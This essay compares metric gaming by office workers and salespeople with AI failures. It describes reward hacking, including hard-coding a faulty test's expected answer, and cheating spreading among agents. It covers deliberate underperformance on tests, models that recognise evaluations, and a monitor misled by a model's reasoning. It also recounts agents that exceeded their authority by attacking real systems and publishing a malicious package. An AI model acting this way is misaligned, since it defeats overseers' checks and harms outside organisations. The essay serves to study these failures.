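An owner who knew that somebody was counting refusals might start refusing requests at random to look careful. People often react this way to a number used to judge them. The refusal count would be a *proxy measure*, a quantity that people record and reward in place of the outcome they want, in this case an agent that strangers cannot misuse. *Gaming* a measure means raising the number without improving the outcome. Information systems researchers described office workers gaming measures long before AI models did so on a large scale.

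### Counting calls

Computers made it easier to measure individual workers. *Computer-based monitoring* (George, 1996) uses the term for collecting information on employees' performance through the computers they work with. *Work Related Monitoring* (2025), a set of reading notes on George's article, cites a 1987 estimate that four to six million American office workers were evaluated at least partly on computer statistics, including telephone operators, airline reservation agents and data-entry clerks. A telephone system could record the number and length of a reservation agent's calls, but not whether callers got the right ticket.

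Critics expected workers to concentrate on what the computer counted and neglect the rest. *Computerized performance monitoring systems* compared 50 monitored clerical workers with 94 people in similar jobs without monitoring. The respondents thought managers cared too much about quantity and too little about quality, but their opinion does not establish that service got worse. A 1991 survey, *The Impact of Computerized Performance Monitoring on Service Work*, covered 1,498 workers in 51 Canadian organisations. It concluded that monitoring may not raise output, and that even if it does, employees do not necessarily value service less. The effect depended on which tasks and whose work the system measured, how often it measured them, and who received the results.

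George found much the same in five organisations. All five collected data on clerical workers in similar ways, but each used it differently to evaluate them. The organisations also differed in worker satisfaction, reported work-related illness and how well workers could balance quantity against quality. George attributed these differences partly to outside economic pressure and partly to which data counted in an evaluation. Five cases are too few to separate these causes, but they suggest that the harm depends less on recording the data than on how managers use it.

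### Sales that nobody had made

In a sales unit of a large European telecommunications company, the numbers themselves became misleading. This differs from the case of a clerk who hurries callers off the phone, where the service may be poor but the number of calls is still correct. *The dark side of computer-mediated control* (da Cunha, Carugati and Leclercq-Vandelannoitte, 2015) is based on 15 months of observation in the unit. Two earlier papers on the unit, *Information Technology and the First-Line Manager's Dilemma* (da Cunha and Carugati, 2009) and *Systems of Transfiguration and the Adoption of IT Under Surveillance* (da Cunha and Carugati, 2013), describe the deception in more detail.

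The unit's staff were supposed to sell simple products, such as broadband connections, to large companies by phone. Most were young and had never sold anything to a business. The field salespeople, who were experienced engineers, visited the same customers and sold them more complex products. Everyone entered their sales and customer calls in a program called Siebel, and the company used these entries to decide bonuses and promotions.

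The unit's general manager, whom the researchers call Mariah, promised sales of $350 million in eight months. The original target had been $330 million in twelve, so the amount due each month rose by 59%. Each salesperson also had to report seven customer calls a day. After the first quarter, recorded sales were on average 15% behind target, and the team managers began to teach their staff other ways to reach it:

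- They claimed orders that customers had placed of their own accord.
- They did paperwork for field salespeople, who in return let them claim part of a sale.
- Once they had reached a quarterly target, they saved any further sales for the next quarter.
- They recorded calls about repairs and deliveries as sales calls.

One manager told her team that claiming revenue the computer had credited to them by mistake was "a way to get revenue without having to sell anything". After his manager reprimanded him for reporting no calls all week, a salesman entered one vague call and copied it 34 times, making 35 calls, or seven for each working day. He said he used to vary the descriptions and times, but "no one does it, so I simply copy and paste".

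Salespeople spent 68% of their day on customer service, which gave them orders they could claim, and 21% on recording this work as sales and calls. At most 11% was left for selling and everything else. The service work had some value, and many of the staff were proud of it, but it was not the selling that the figures were supposed to measure.

The targets also made real sales harder. Mariah set each team's targets for calls and records by the number of people in it, including anyone away on a course, so managers kept new staff out of most training sessions to have them at their desks entering data. In meetings, managers asked what people had reported, not how they sold, and one offered champagne to whoever entered the most potential sales in a month.

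According to IÉSEG's *New study reveals pressure on middle managers can lead to unethical behavior*, an interview with da Cunha, the desk unit's results looked so good that the company cut its field sales force and hired more desk salespeople. But the desk salespeople mostly recorded sales that the field force had made.

### Who was deceiving whom

Pirkkalainen and Salo correctly summarise the 2015 article as showing that managers' monitoring led to deception, but they omit that the team managers organised much of the deception. *Middle Managers and Corruptive Routine Translation* (2017), a later article on the same unit, concludes that these managers coerced their subordinates into deceiving upper management. The most important monitoring was therefore that of the managers themselves, whose bonuses and careers depended on their teams' figures.

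In the IÉSEG interview, da Cunha says the salespeople did not seem to file false reports for the money. They complained that false reporting was unethical and took up their time, and they usually stopped once they had met a target. Senior managers then set a higher target for the next quarter, and the pressure returned. People may prefer not to tell a researcher that they lied for a bonus, so this account is not conclusive. But the complaints are credible, since an observer who spent months in the office could see how much work the false records took.

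Insurance Journal's *How Middle Managers Coerce Employees into Deceiving Upper Management* (2017) reports that the researchers think their findings may help explain larger scandals, such as the one at Wells Fargo. Salespeople there, under pressure to meet sales goals, opened two million accounts without customers' permission.

The 2015 article distinguishes *tightly coupled* systems, which record work automatically, from *loosely coupled* ones such as Siebel, in which employees report their own work. McBride (2019), in *The Purpose of an Information System*, reanalysed the article's quotations and doubts that tighter coupling would do much to prevent gaming. A system can log a call automatically, but somebody still has to decide whether it was a sales call. People whose aims conflict with the company's will also find something else to manipulate. An automatic log would have stopped the salesman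 from copying one call 34 times, but he could still have phoned customers who had no need to talk to him.

### Schools and platform workers

*Ethical Implications of IT-enabled Information Flows Conceived as Intermediaries or Mediators* (Cecez-Kecmanovic and Marjanovic, 2015) examines what happened when the Australian government published schools' results in national tests. The tests began in 2008 and covered reading, writing and arithmetic in four year groups. Schools could not simply type in better results, because their pupils all took the same tests. At first only schools, pupils and parents saw the results. Schools used them to assess themselves, and their response was overwhelmingly positive. In January 2010 the government published the results of about 9,500 schools on a website called My School. Newspapers turned them into league tables, people began to speak of "good" and "bad" schools,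 and the Senate held two inquiries.

Education researchers have described how teachers moved lessons and assessment towards what the tests covered, and how schools added regular tests of their own. A rise in scores could then mean that children read better or that they had practised for the test. Marjanovic and Cecez-Kecmanovic continued the study in *Exploring the tension between transparency and datification effects of open government IS* (2017) and found that the data's original meaning became distorted as more people reinterpreted the figures and adapted their behaviour to suit their own goals. As in George's five organisations, similar data had different effects depending on how people used them.

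*Algorithmic management* is the use of software to assign, monitor and evaluate work in place of a supervisor. Uber, for example, uses its app to encourage drivers to work longer hours, discourage them from using their phones at the wheel and collect passengers' ratings. By 2017 some drivers were arranging to log off at the same time, so that the app would register a shortage and raise fares. The app counted the available drivers correctly, but the drivers had created the shortage themselves. People who know what an automatic measure triggers can therefore game it even when it is accurate.

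Rewards can also reduce the behavior they are meant to encourage. Benbya and colleagues cite a 2023 study of websites about cosmetic medicine that paid users to contribute. Contributions stayed the same or fell, because people typically did only the minimum needed to get paid.

### How much a high score is worth

A simple model shows how much a measure can lose. Suppose a person's score *M* is their true value *V* plus an error *E*. Both are normally distributed with a mean of zero, so an average performer has a value of 0, and the error is independent of the value. Then:

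expected *V* given *M* = *M* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*E*))

Here "var" is the variance, a measure of how spread out a quantity is. If both variances are 1, a score of 3 implies an expected value of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, because people with very high scores have usually been lucky as well as good. If gaming raises the variance of the error to 4, the same score implies an expected value of only 3 × 1/5 = 0.6.

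Raising the error variance from 1 to 4 also raises the share of people who score 3 or more from about 2% to about 9%. A manager who counts top performers would see more than four times as many, although nobody has improved.

The formula leaves out deliberate manipulation because it treats gaming as random noise, unrelated to a person's real performance. But the people furthest below a target have the most reason to inflate their figures. If everyone inflates their score just enough to reach the target, all the scores are the same and the manager learns nothing from them. The ranking can also reverse. One salesperson may sell five contracts and report five, while another sells one, uses the time saved to find five more to claim, and reports six. Gaming can also reduce real performance, as it did when managers kept new salespeople away from their training.

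### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means that an AI system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. It can start in training when a program grades the model's work, for example by running tests on its code. If a trick passes the tests, training reinforces it just as it would a good solution.

Suppose a model has to write a program that adds two numbers, and one test wrongly expects 2 + 3 to equal 6. A correct program returns 5 and fails that test. A model can get a perfect score by adding a line that returns 6 whenever the inputs are 2 and 3, but the program then gives the wrong answer for those inputs.

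Rates of reward hacking vary greatly with the task, so a single rate for a model means little without a description of the test. In 2025 the evaluation group METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) by OpenAI's model o3 at one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set. The model could see the scoring program in the first set, which may explain much of the difference.

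Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to change the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain why if they could not complete the task. Honest agents could therefore report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it passed by changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs.

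### How cheating spreads among agents

Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in. About 80% of the agents used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the results for the other models are less detailed.

When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each other's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence added to their instructions, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

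Vaid then added to the shared record code from agents that had cheated, and labelled that code as accepted. The table gives the share of agents that cheated after seeing the code.

| Model | No accepted cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. So not all models tend to copy, though Vaid tested only one of Anthropic's models.

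An accepted cheat could influence an agent by showing that cheating was permitted or by showing how to do it, and the evidence supports both. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheating agent cut copying from 96% to 68%, so permission matters. But most agents still copied the code, which suggests that having a working method matters too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code still cheated. A company that catches a cheat may therefore still see more cheating if other agents can read the code.

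Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled as accepted. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share that cheated was only 12% after three rounds.

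The effect of these warnings depended heavily on their timing. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it had already been accepted.

Evidence on whether the cheating habit lasts is mixed. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap was smaller, at 39% compared with 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

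These experiments show that a cheat can spread quickly under conditions that favour it. They don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because every task was a programming problem that no honest agent could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

### Salespeople and agents compared

The sales unit and the AI teams both had a badly chosen measure, and in both, honest work was unlikely to earn the required score. Untrained salespeople had little chance of reaching Mariah's target by selling, and no correct program could pass the faulty test. Colleagues also supplied a dishonest method and a reason to think it was acceptable. The salesman who copied his calls because nobody bothered to vary them was following what others did, much like an agent that copies accepted code. Vaid explains the agents' behaviour using research on this kind of social influence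 among people.

The biggest difference is who does the gaming. Salespeople and their managers decided what to enter in Siebel, and the software just stored it. With reward hacking, the AI system that does the work also finds the way to game the measure, and the employee who assigned the task may not know. Fixing that employee's incentives would not remove the problem.

Training can also build the habit into a model. The salespeople usually stopped over-reporting once they met their targets, and they could have stopped for good in a job without such targets. A model that learns a trick in training keeps it in every copy and conversation. Vaid cites several studies in which reward hacking learned on some tasks carried over to unrelated ones. Vaid's own experiments did not retrain the models, so the agents learned nothing permanent. The habit's spread within teams is therefore a separate problem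 from the effects of training.

Researchers also cannot learn an AI system's motives by interviewing it. The salespeople's explanations were imperfect evidence, but the researchers could compare them with months of observed behaviour and with the managers' accounts. Vaid's agents often wrote that they were copying a cheat because the team had accepted it. But a model's written reasoning can omit what caused its behaviour, and training that penalises suspicious reasoning can teach a model to conceal its intent. Vaid therefore relied mainly on changing one label and comparing the results. This would have been almost impossible in the sales unit, because nobody could rerun the same week with one sentence removed.

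Some of the remedies are similar in that they keep one source of information away from those who would gain by manipulating it. In the IÉSEG interview, da Cunha recommends that companies stop using the same figures to judge employees and to plan strategy, because people who feel judged by a figure have a reason to distort it. Vaid recommends accepting an agent's code only after it has passed hidden tests. The telecommunications company could also have phoned a few dozen customers and asked whether a desk salesperson had persuaded them to buy anything.

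### An idea with several origins

The research on monitoring meets the first two conditions of the anticipation test. The 2009 paper on the sales unit describes how pressure to meet a recorded target led people to improve the record instead of the work. For the third condition, the best example from a deployed system is OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. The process was broadly similar, because developers rewarded users' approval as a proxy and the model apparently got better at earning it. Vaid's results are more precise but come from experiments, so they cannot meet the condition alone.

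Information systems researchers deserve only part of the credit. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed mathematically why people who are paid for the measurable parts of a job neglect the rest. AI researchers were writing about reward hacking by 2016, and their warning was closer to what later happened because it concerned a system that exploits its own measure of success.

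The study of the sales unit also describes how a false number moves through an organisation. Team managers asked for it, their superiors presented it as proof of success, and the company cut the wrong jobs because of it. The same could happen in a firm that compares teams of AI agents by the number of tasks they complete. To find out whether it does, a researcher would have to trace a gamed score from the agent that produced it to a decision based on it.

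## Failures that arise from the AI system itself

Several failures, including reward hacking, start with the behaviour of the AI system itself, even if its users are honest and nobody has attacked it. By 2020 some information systems researchers were warning that their theories might not fit AI, but they said much less about what an AI system might do wrong.

### Five assumptions about software

In *The Rise of Human Machines*, Schuetz and Venkatesh (2020) identify five assumptions the field had made about how people interact with software. They argue that AI challenges all five, which limits how much of the field's existing knowledge applies to AI. The table gives illustrative examples.

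| Assumption | Ordinary software | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Direction: people use the system | A clerk opens a program and gives it commands | An agent works alone and asks the clerk for documents |
| The system is unaware of its surroundings | A spreadsheet adds up the same way in an office or a laboratory | A model can often tell from a request who wrote it and why |
| People can understand what its functions do | A manual explains each button | Nobody can list everything a model might do |
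| It is reliable | The same entry gives the same result | A chatbot may answer the same question in two ways |
| People know when they are using it | A user has to log on | A customer may not realise that an AI model wrote a reply |

The assumption that people direct the technology they use was already doubtful on platforms such as Uber. Stewart and Mousavi Baygi argue in *Use, Delegation, or Beyond?* (2021) that the concept of "use" no longer describes platform work, because people there work for the algorithms.

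In *Managing Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Nicholas Berente and colleagues identified three properties that make AI hard to manage. It acts without human intervention (autonomy), changes with data and experience (learning), and is hard for many people to understand (inscrutability). In *The Next Generation of Research on IS Use* (2021), Aaron Baird and Likoebe Maruping proposed that information systems researchers study *delegation*, the handing of a task, with some authority over how to do it, to a person or a system. In their framework, people and systems each have abilities, a role and preferences, and they appraise each other, distribute the work and coordinate it.

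The mention of preferences allows for a system that steers towards a different result from the one its owner wants. But a theory of delegation does not explain how a system could develop preferences that nobody gave it. The five assumptions have a similar limit. A researcher can use them to see where old theories may fail, but not to predict what harm will follow, so they do not meet the second condition of the anticipation test.

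### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Companies often *fine-tune* an AI model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for code with insecure code, without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

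A comparison model was trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for the code for a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so the flaws in the code were not enough to cause broad misalignment. A plausible explanation is that the original examples made the model more likely to act like an assistant that harms the person it is helping, on other subjects as well as code. Another version misbehaved only when a request contained a particular trigger, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

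Few companies would deliberately train a model on insecure code, and the 20% figure depends on which questions the researchers picked. Reward hacking is a more ordinary way for bad examples to enter training. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, includes an experiment with a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to be more willing to exploit flaws in its scoring. When given a simulated task that it could not complete honestly, this version attacked a simulated outside company in 38% of runs (with a margin of error from about 26% to 52%). Eight of Anthropic's production models, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, never did so.

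This is a smaller leap than Betley's team found, because attacking the company was also a way to get the answer the task asked for. But the comparison with ordinary Opus 4.8 is strong evidence that training on one kind of cheating can make a model more willing to do something much worse.

Both results contradict the assumption that people can understand what a system's functions do. A programmer who changes the tax rules in a payroll program may accidentally break another function, but can trace which functions use those rules and test them. A company that fine-tunes a model to write insurance letters has no list of the other behaviours that might change, so it would have to test behaviour unrelated to insurance without knowing where to look.

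### Deception of users and developers

Here, an AI system deceives someone when it gives them false or misleading information in a way that helps it reach a result. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for this behaviour by testing for *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task. In one test, a model came across a document saying that developers would not release the model if it scored above 50% on chemistry questions. OpenAI's o3 sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose.

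Across all tests, o3 took covert actions 13% of the time. After researchers trained it to reason about written rules against such behaviour, the rate fell to 0.4%. In a smaller model, o4-mini, it fell from 8.7% to 0.3%. A few serious cases remained after the training. The tests were designed to tempt the models, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

A model can mislead people without any proven intention to do so. In one incident that Anthropic assessed, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computers while writing repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later gave the record to a monitor, an AI model that checks other models' work for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the written reasoning led it to conclude that no real systems were at risk. When the researchers showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

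It is unclear whether Mythos 5 was deceiving anyone. It more readily admitted possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, and measurements of its internal activity weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. But Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence. The company concedes that in July it had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed.

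Schuetz and Venkatesh's assumption about transparency comes closest to covering AI systems that give misleading accounts of themselves, but it concerns systems that are hard to understand, which is a different problem. In the Robodebt case, investigators could check the calculation without relying on the department's explanations. When a manager asks an AI agent to explain its work, the same system produces both the work and the explanation.

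### Behaviour that changes during a test

Schoen's team could not be sure that their training had worked as well as it appeared to. After the training, the models mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers therefore edited the written reasoning and let the models continue. Models took fewer covert actions when the edited reasoning stated that they were in a test, and more when it stated that they were not. So part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising tests.

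AI models can distinguish tests from real use fairly well. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and conversations, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that given one random example of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since 2025.

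In the Mythos 5 incident, the model made the opposite error. It treated the real internet as a simulation and behaved worse, apparently because it considered harm in a simulation acceptable. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards assuming they are in a simulation when uncertain, because much of their training takes place in simulated environments. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that the website or program it was using was not real. It was right in those cases, but they gave it practice in reasoning that later led to real damage.

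A model that recognizes a test can therefore look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on what it treats as acceptable in tests. Anthropic had this difficulty when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation for its newer models. In some runs the models took harmful actions, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. These results don't show how often the models would take such actions on a real network.

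A language model can learn to tell tests from real use, which breaks the assumption that a system is unaware of its surroundings. In a well-known precedent from ordinary software, American regulators revealed in 2015 that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that program, and an investigator could find it in the code. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anybody having decided that it should, and an investigator would not find that ability in any line of code.

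### Agents that exceed their authority

The clearest recent evidence of AI agents going beyond what anyone had authorised comes from Anthropic's assessment of four incidents, all in exercises that measured how well a model could break into computers. The model had to get a hidden piece of information from a practice machine. It was told that it had no internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and gave it access. It was not told which systems it was allowed to attack. Seven runs reached real systems belonging to other organisations, and each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

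| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, from which 15 outside systems installed it | Explained them away, and in later reruns stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| An internal research model | Broke into accounts belonging to others | Decided that it was on a copy of the internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake |
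| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's | Accepted that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into others' systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

Anthropic had reported three of the incidents in July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It then thought they were closer to operational failures, in which the models had honestly mistaken real targets for simulated ones. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the exercises with altered evidence. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown single results from the original run, without the history, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than the model had been during the task. The evidence had been clear enough, but the model had interpreted it in a way that let the work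 continue. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning* and lists it beside *recklessness*, a willingness to continue a task even when this could do harm.

The models did not all respond to the same remedy. When the researchers added clues that the attack on the company was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Clearer signs that its surroundings were real led Mythos 5 to admit possible harm more often, but hardly changed what it did. The internal research model stopped by itself in the original run but carried on in most reruns, so its better result may have been due to chance.

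Every model worked on the task it had been given rather than a goal of its own, and none worked with other agents. The failures were in how the models carried out their tasks, which the definition of misalignment also covers. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells a model to carry out an attack. But in simulated software work that had nothing to do with security, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its environment in about 60% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 almost never did.

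The assumption about direction fails here because the person who set the task no longer decided what the system acted on. The assumption that people know when they are using a system also fails, for the people at the organisations that installed the package, who had not asked for an AI agent's help and did not know that one was involved. They are usees in Clarke and Davison's sense.

A management decision also contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Employees found the other version much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. OpenAI made a similar choice when it released the flattering GPT-4o update. In both cases, people's liking for the product outweighed weak signs of a problem.

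### Could the field have foreseen these failures?

These failures do not meet the anticipation test for information systems research, since nobody has pointed to an early study in the field that explains how they come about. That does not settle whether the field could have foreseen them. But most of the necessary reasoning was available long before modern language models, so the field may bear some blame for missing them.

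*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued that learning machines can develop strategies their makers did not expect and can act too fast for people to step in. People therefore had to be sure that the purpose they gave a machine was the one they really wanted. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) added that systems with very different goals would have the same reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. A chess robot, for example, cannot win if it is unplugged. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, applied such reasoning to machine learning. In one example, a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster.

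None of them needed to observe a deployed system. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers give a system a measure of success.
2. The system searches for actions that score well on it.
3. The search can turn up actions that nobody thought of, including some that people would forbid.
4. Unless something in the measure counts against those actions, the system has no reason to avoid them.

Exceeding authority follows almost directly from pursuing a higher score, because a limit on what the system may do is an obstacle to that score. Deception follows if the person giving the score sees only the system's report, since a false report may then score as well as good work. Behaving differently during tests follows if developers correct only the behaviour they can see. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, analyses a version of this in which a model behaves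 well in training so that its developers will not change it.

These arguments describe idealised systems that pursue a goal consistently, which today's language models do only roughly. Still, when Mythos 5 needed to pay for something to continue, it looked for cryptocurrency, the kind of step Omohundro expected from a system with almost any goal. Wiener's worry about speed fits this behaviour less well. The runs lasted for hours, so there was time to intervene, but nobody was watching closely enough.

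Training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code can have broad effects, such as leading it to praise the enslavement of humans. A search for high scores does not obviously explain this. Betley's team found the effect by accident, and it surprised other specialists, so it would be unreasonable to expect business school researchers to have predicted it.

For the other three failures, information systems researchers had access to the right ideas. Their explanation of destructive systems borrowed Ashby's principle of requisite variety, which comes from cybernetics, the discipline Wiener founded. They seem to have been held back by the habit, which Benbya and colleagues criticise, of examining consequences only after they have appeared in practice. A survey of employees or a year of fieldwork in a sales office can reveal only what installed systems already do, and before 2022 few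 organisations had installed a system that could deceive anyone or choose its own targets.

This explanation is incomplete, because Schuetz and Venkatesh, like Baird and Maruping, looked ahead and asked how people would work with more independent systems. If they had combined that question with the field's own evidence on gamed targets, they might have asked what such a system would do with a badly chosen target. The 2022 editorial on the dark side of AI still defined AI by its ability to achieve goals that people had set in advance, which suggests that the field's definitions, as well as its methods, made that question harder to ask.

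### The case that organisations still decide the outcome

Some scholars deny that these failures call for a fundamentally new way of thinking about technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects on society depend more on how fast people and organisations change, so they want many defences against its risks, of which alignment is only one. Narayanan and Kapoor had put the position more strongly in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They described AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and rejected the idea of AI as an agent that determines its own future.

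The incidents of 2026 were an obvious challenge to this view. In the best-known one, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how they were being graded. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) nevertheless treats such cases as primarily a security problem. It argues that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions, and that the incident would have been prevented by known methods of *AI control*, which restrict and monitor what a system can do whether or not it is aligned.

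Anthropic's four incidents support them. The company believes that none would have happened if the test environment had been cut off from the internet as intended. The instructions did not say what was out of bounds. Even the model's tendencies depended partly on managers' decision about which version to release. This resembles what happened in the hospitals, where the same ordering system preceded a rise in deaths in Pittsburgh but not at a second hospital that had prepared better.

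Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from able to do serious harm. The reaction was fierce. In their view, society gets warnings early enough to act on them, if companies can be made liable for what their agents do.

The main objection is that the same configuration mistake would have been harmless with passive software. A spreadsheet connected to the internet by accident does not break into anything. The mistake gave Mythos 5 an opportunity, but the model still had to look for a way out, find it and keep going despite signs that the damage was real. (The objection is weaker for Opus 4.7. An ordinary attack program aimed at the fictional company's name might also have hit the real one.)

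Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, which did not depend on a configuration mistake. In a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access.

The best evidence for the objection comes from comparing models under the same conditions. In Anthropic's simulation of its own incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The hospitals had shown that the same software can also have different results in different organisations, so a full explanation has to cover both the model and its surroundings.

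A simple formula makes the relation clearer:

harmful runs = all runs × chance of access × chance that the model acts harmfully × chance that nobody stops it

Suppose a company runs an exercise like Anthropic's 10,000 times, mistakenly gives the model internet access in one run out of every 1,000, and has nobody watching. A model that acts harmfully 80% of the time would produce 8 harmful runs, and one that does so 30% of the time would produce 3. If the company kept the worse model but cut its mistakes to one in 10,000, it would expect 0.8 harmful runs. In this example, better security prevents more harmful runs than a better model does, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect.

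But the chance of access is small only when access is accidental. Many companies now give agents internet access on purpose, because the agents can do little without it. The chance is then 100%, and the worse model would produce 8,000 harmful runs instead of 3,000. Ordinary tasks give a model far less incentive to cause harm than this exercise did, so the real numbers should be much lower. Even so, the more access people give an agent, the more it matters how the agent behaves and whether somebody can stop it.

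The formula also treats the factors as independent, which they may not be. Mythos 5's written reasoning made the monitor less likely to notice the attack, so the model's behaviour reduced the chance that anyone would stop it. If more capable models also become better at finding gaps in security, organisations will have less control over the first factor too. The main dispute is probably over whether organisations can keep control as models become more capable. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that, with the right investment, control methods can keep up. Anthropic thinks current training can probably fix the specific faults it found, but calls robust alignment of extremely powerful models an unsolved problem.

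The two sides disagree less than they used to. Kapoor and Narayanan now write that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, as opposed to widespread use. Information systems researchers also paid too little attention to these risks, for much the same reason.

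Engineers who study accidents in safety-critical industries have a method that could combine the two positions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies this method, which models an organisation and its technology as a structure of controls and identifies where control can fail. An investigator could place the wrong configuration, the vague instructions, the model's persistence and the misled monitor in one diagram. The method does not explain why a model persists, but investigators who use it do not have to choose between blaming the model and blaming the company.

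### How the field now studies delegation

Information systems researchers have since begun to study delegation seriously. In *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, Jonny Holmström (2026) argues that companies often give an AI system authority without deciding to. In his example, a system at first drafts replies to customers' questions about bills, and an employee checks and sends them. Then somebody adds a button that sends the draft with one click, or lets the system update the customer's record. Each change looks like a small convenience, but the system now acts for the company.

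The step is risky because AI can do one task well and fail at another that looks almost the same. A system may explain a standard fee correctly but mishandle a customer who cannot pay it. Holmström argues that "capability is not authority" and proposes a *delegation contract*, an internal record of what a system may and may not do, what evidence it needs before acting, when it must stop and ask, and who is accountable. The contract might allow the billing system to send a standard message about an invoice if the records match, but never to waive a charge. Managers would review the contract after every change to the model or the work.

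Anthropic's incidents suggest that such a contract could help, but only to a point. It would have made somebody write down which systems were out of bounds, and Opus 4.7 did respond to information about authorisation. Holmström also separates authority from *permissions*, the technical access that makes an action possible, and the incidents happened because the models had access that nobody had meant to give them. But a contract that tells a system when to stop works only if the system recognises when that moment has come, and Mythos 5 tended to conclude that it had not. In Anthropic's later tests, some models argued that publishing a malicious package was not really an attack. The most important limits therefore have to be ones the system cannot cross, whatever it concludes.

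Other researchers rely on norms rather than contracts. *Guardrails for Human-AI Ecologies*, which Thomas Grisold, Nicholas Berente and Stefan Seidel published in MIS Quarterly (2025), argues that people and AI agents also need shared norms because no rule book covers every situation. Some of these norms emerge when people and agents adjust to events that contradict their expectations. The article advises managers to design for predictability, watch which norms develop and intervene if necessary. Intervening may be hard, since the norm that cheating was acceptable emerged among many of Vaid's agents and spread within a few rounds.

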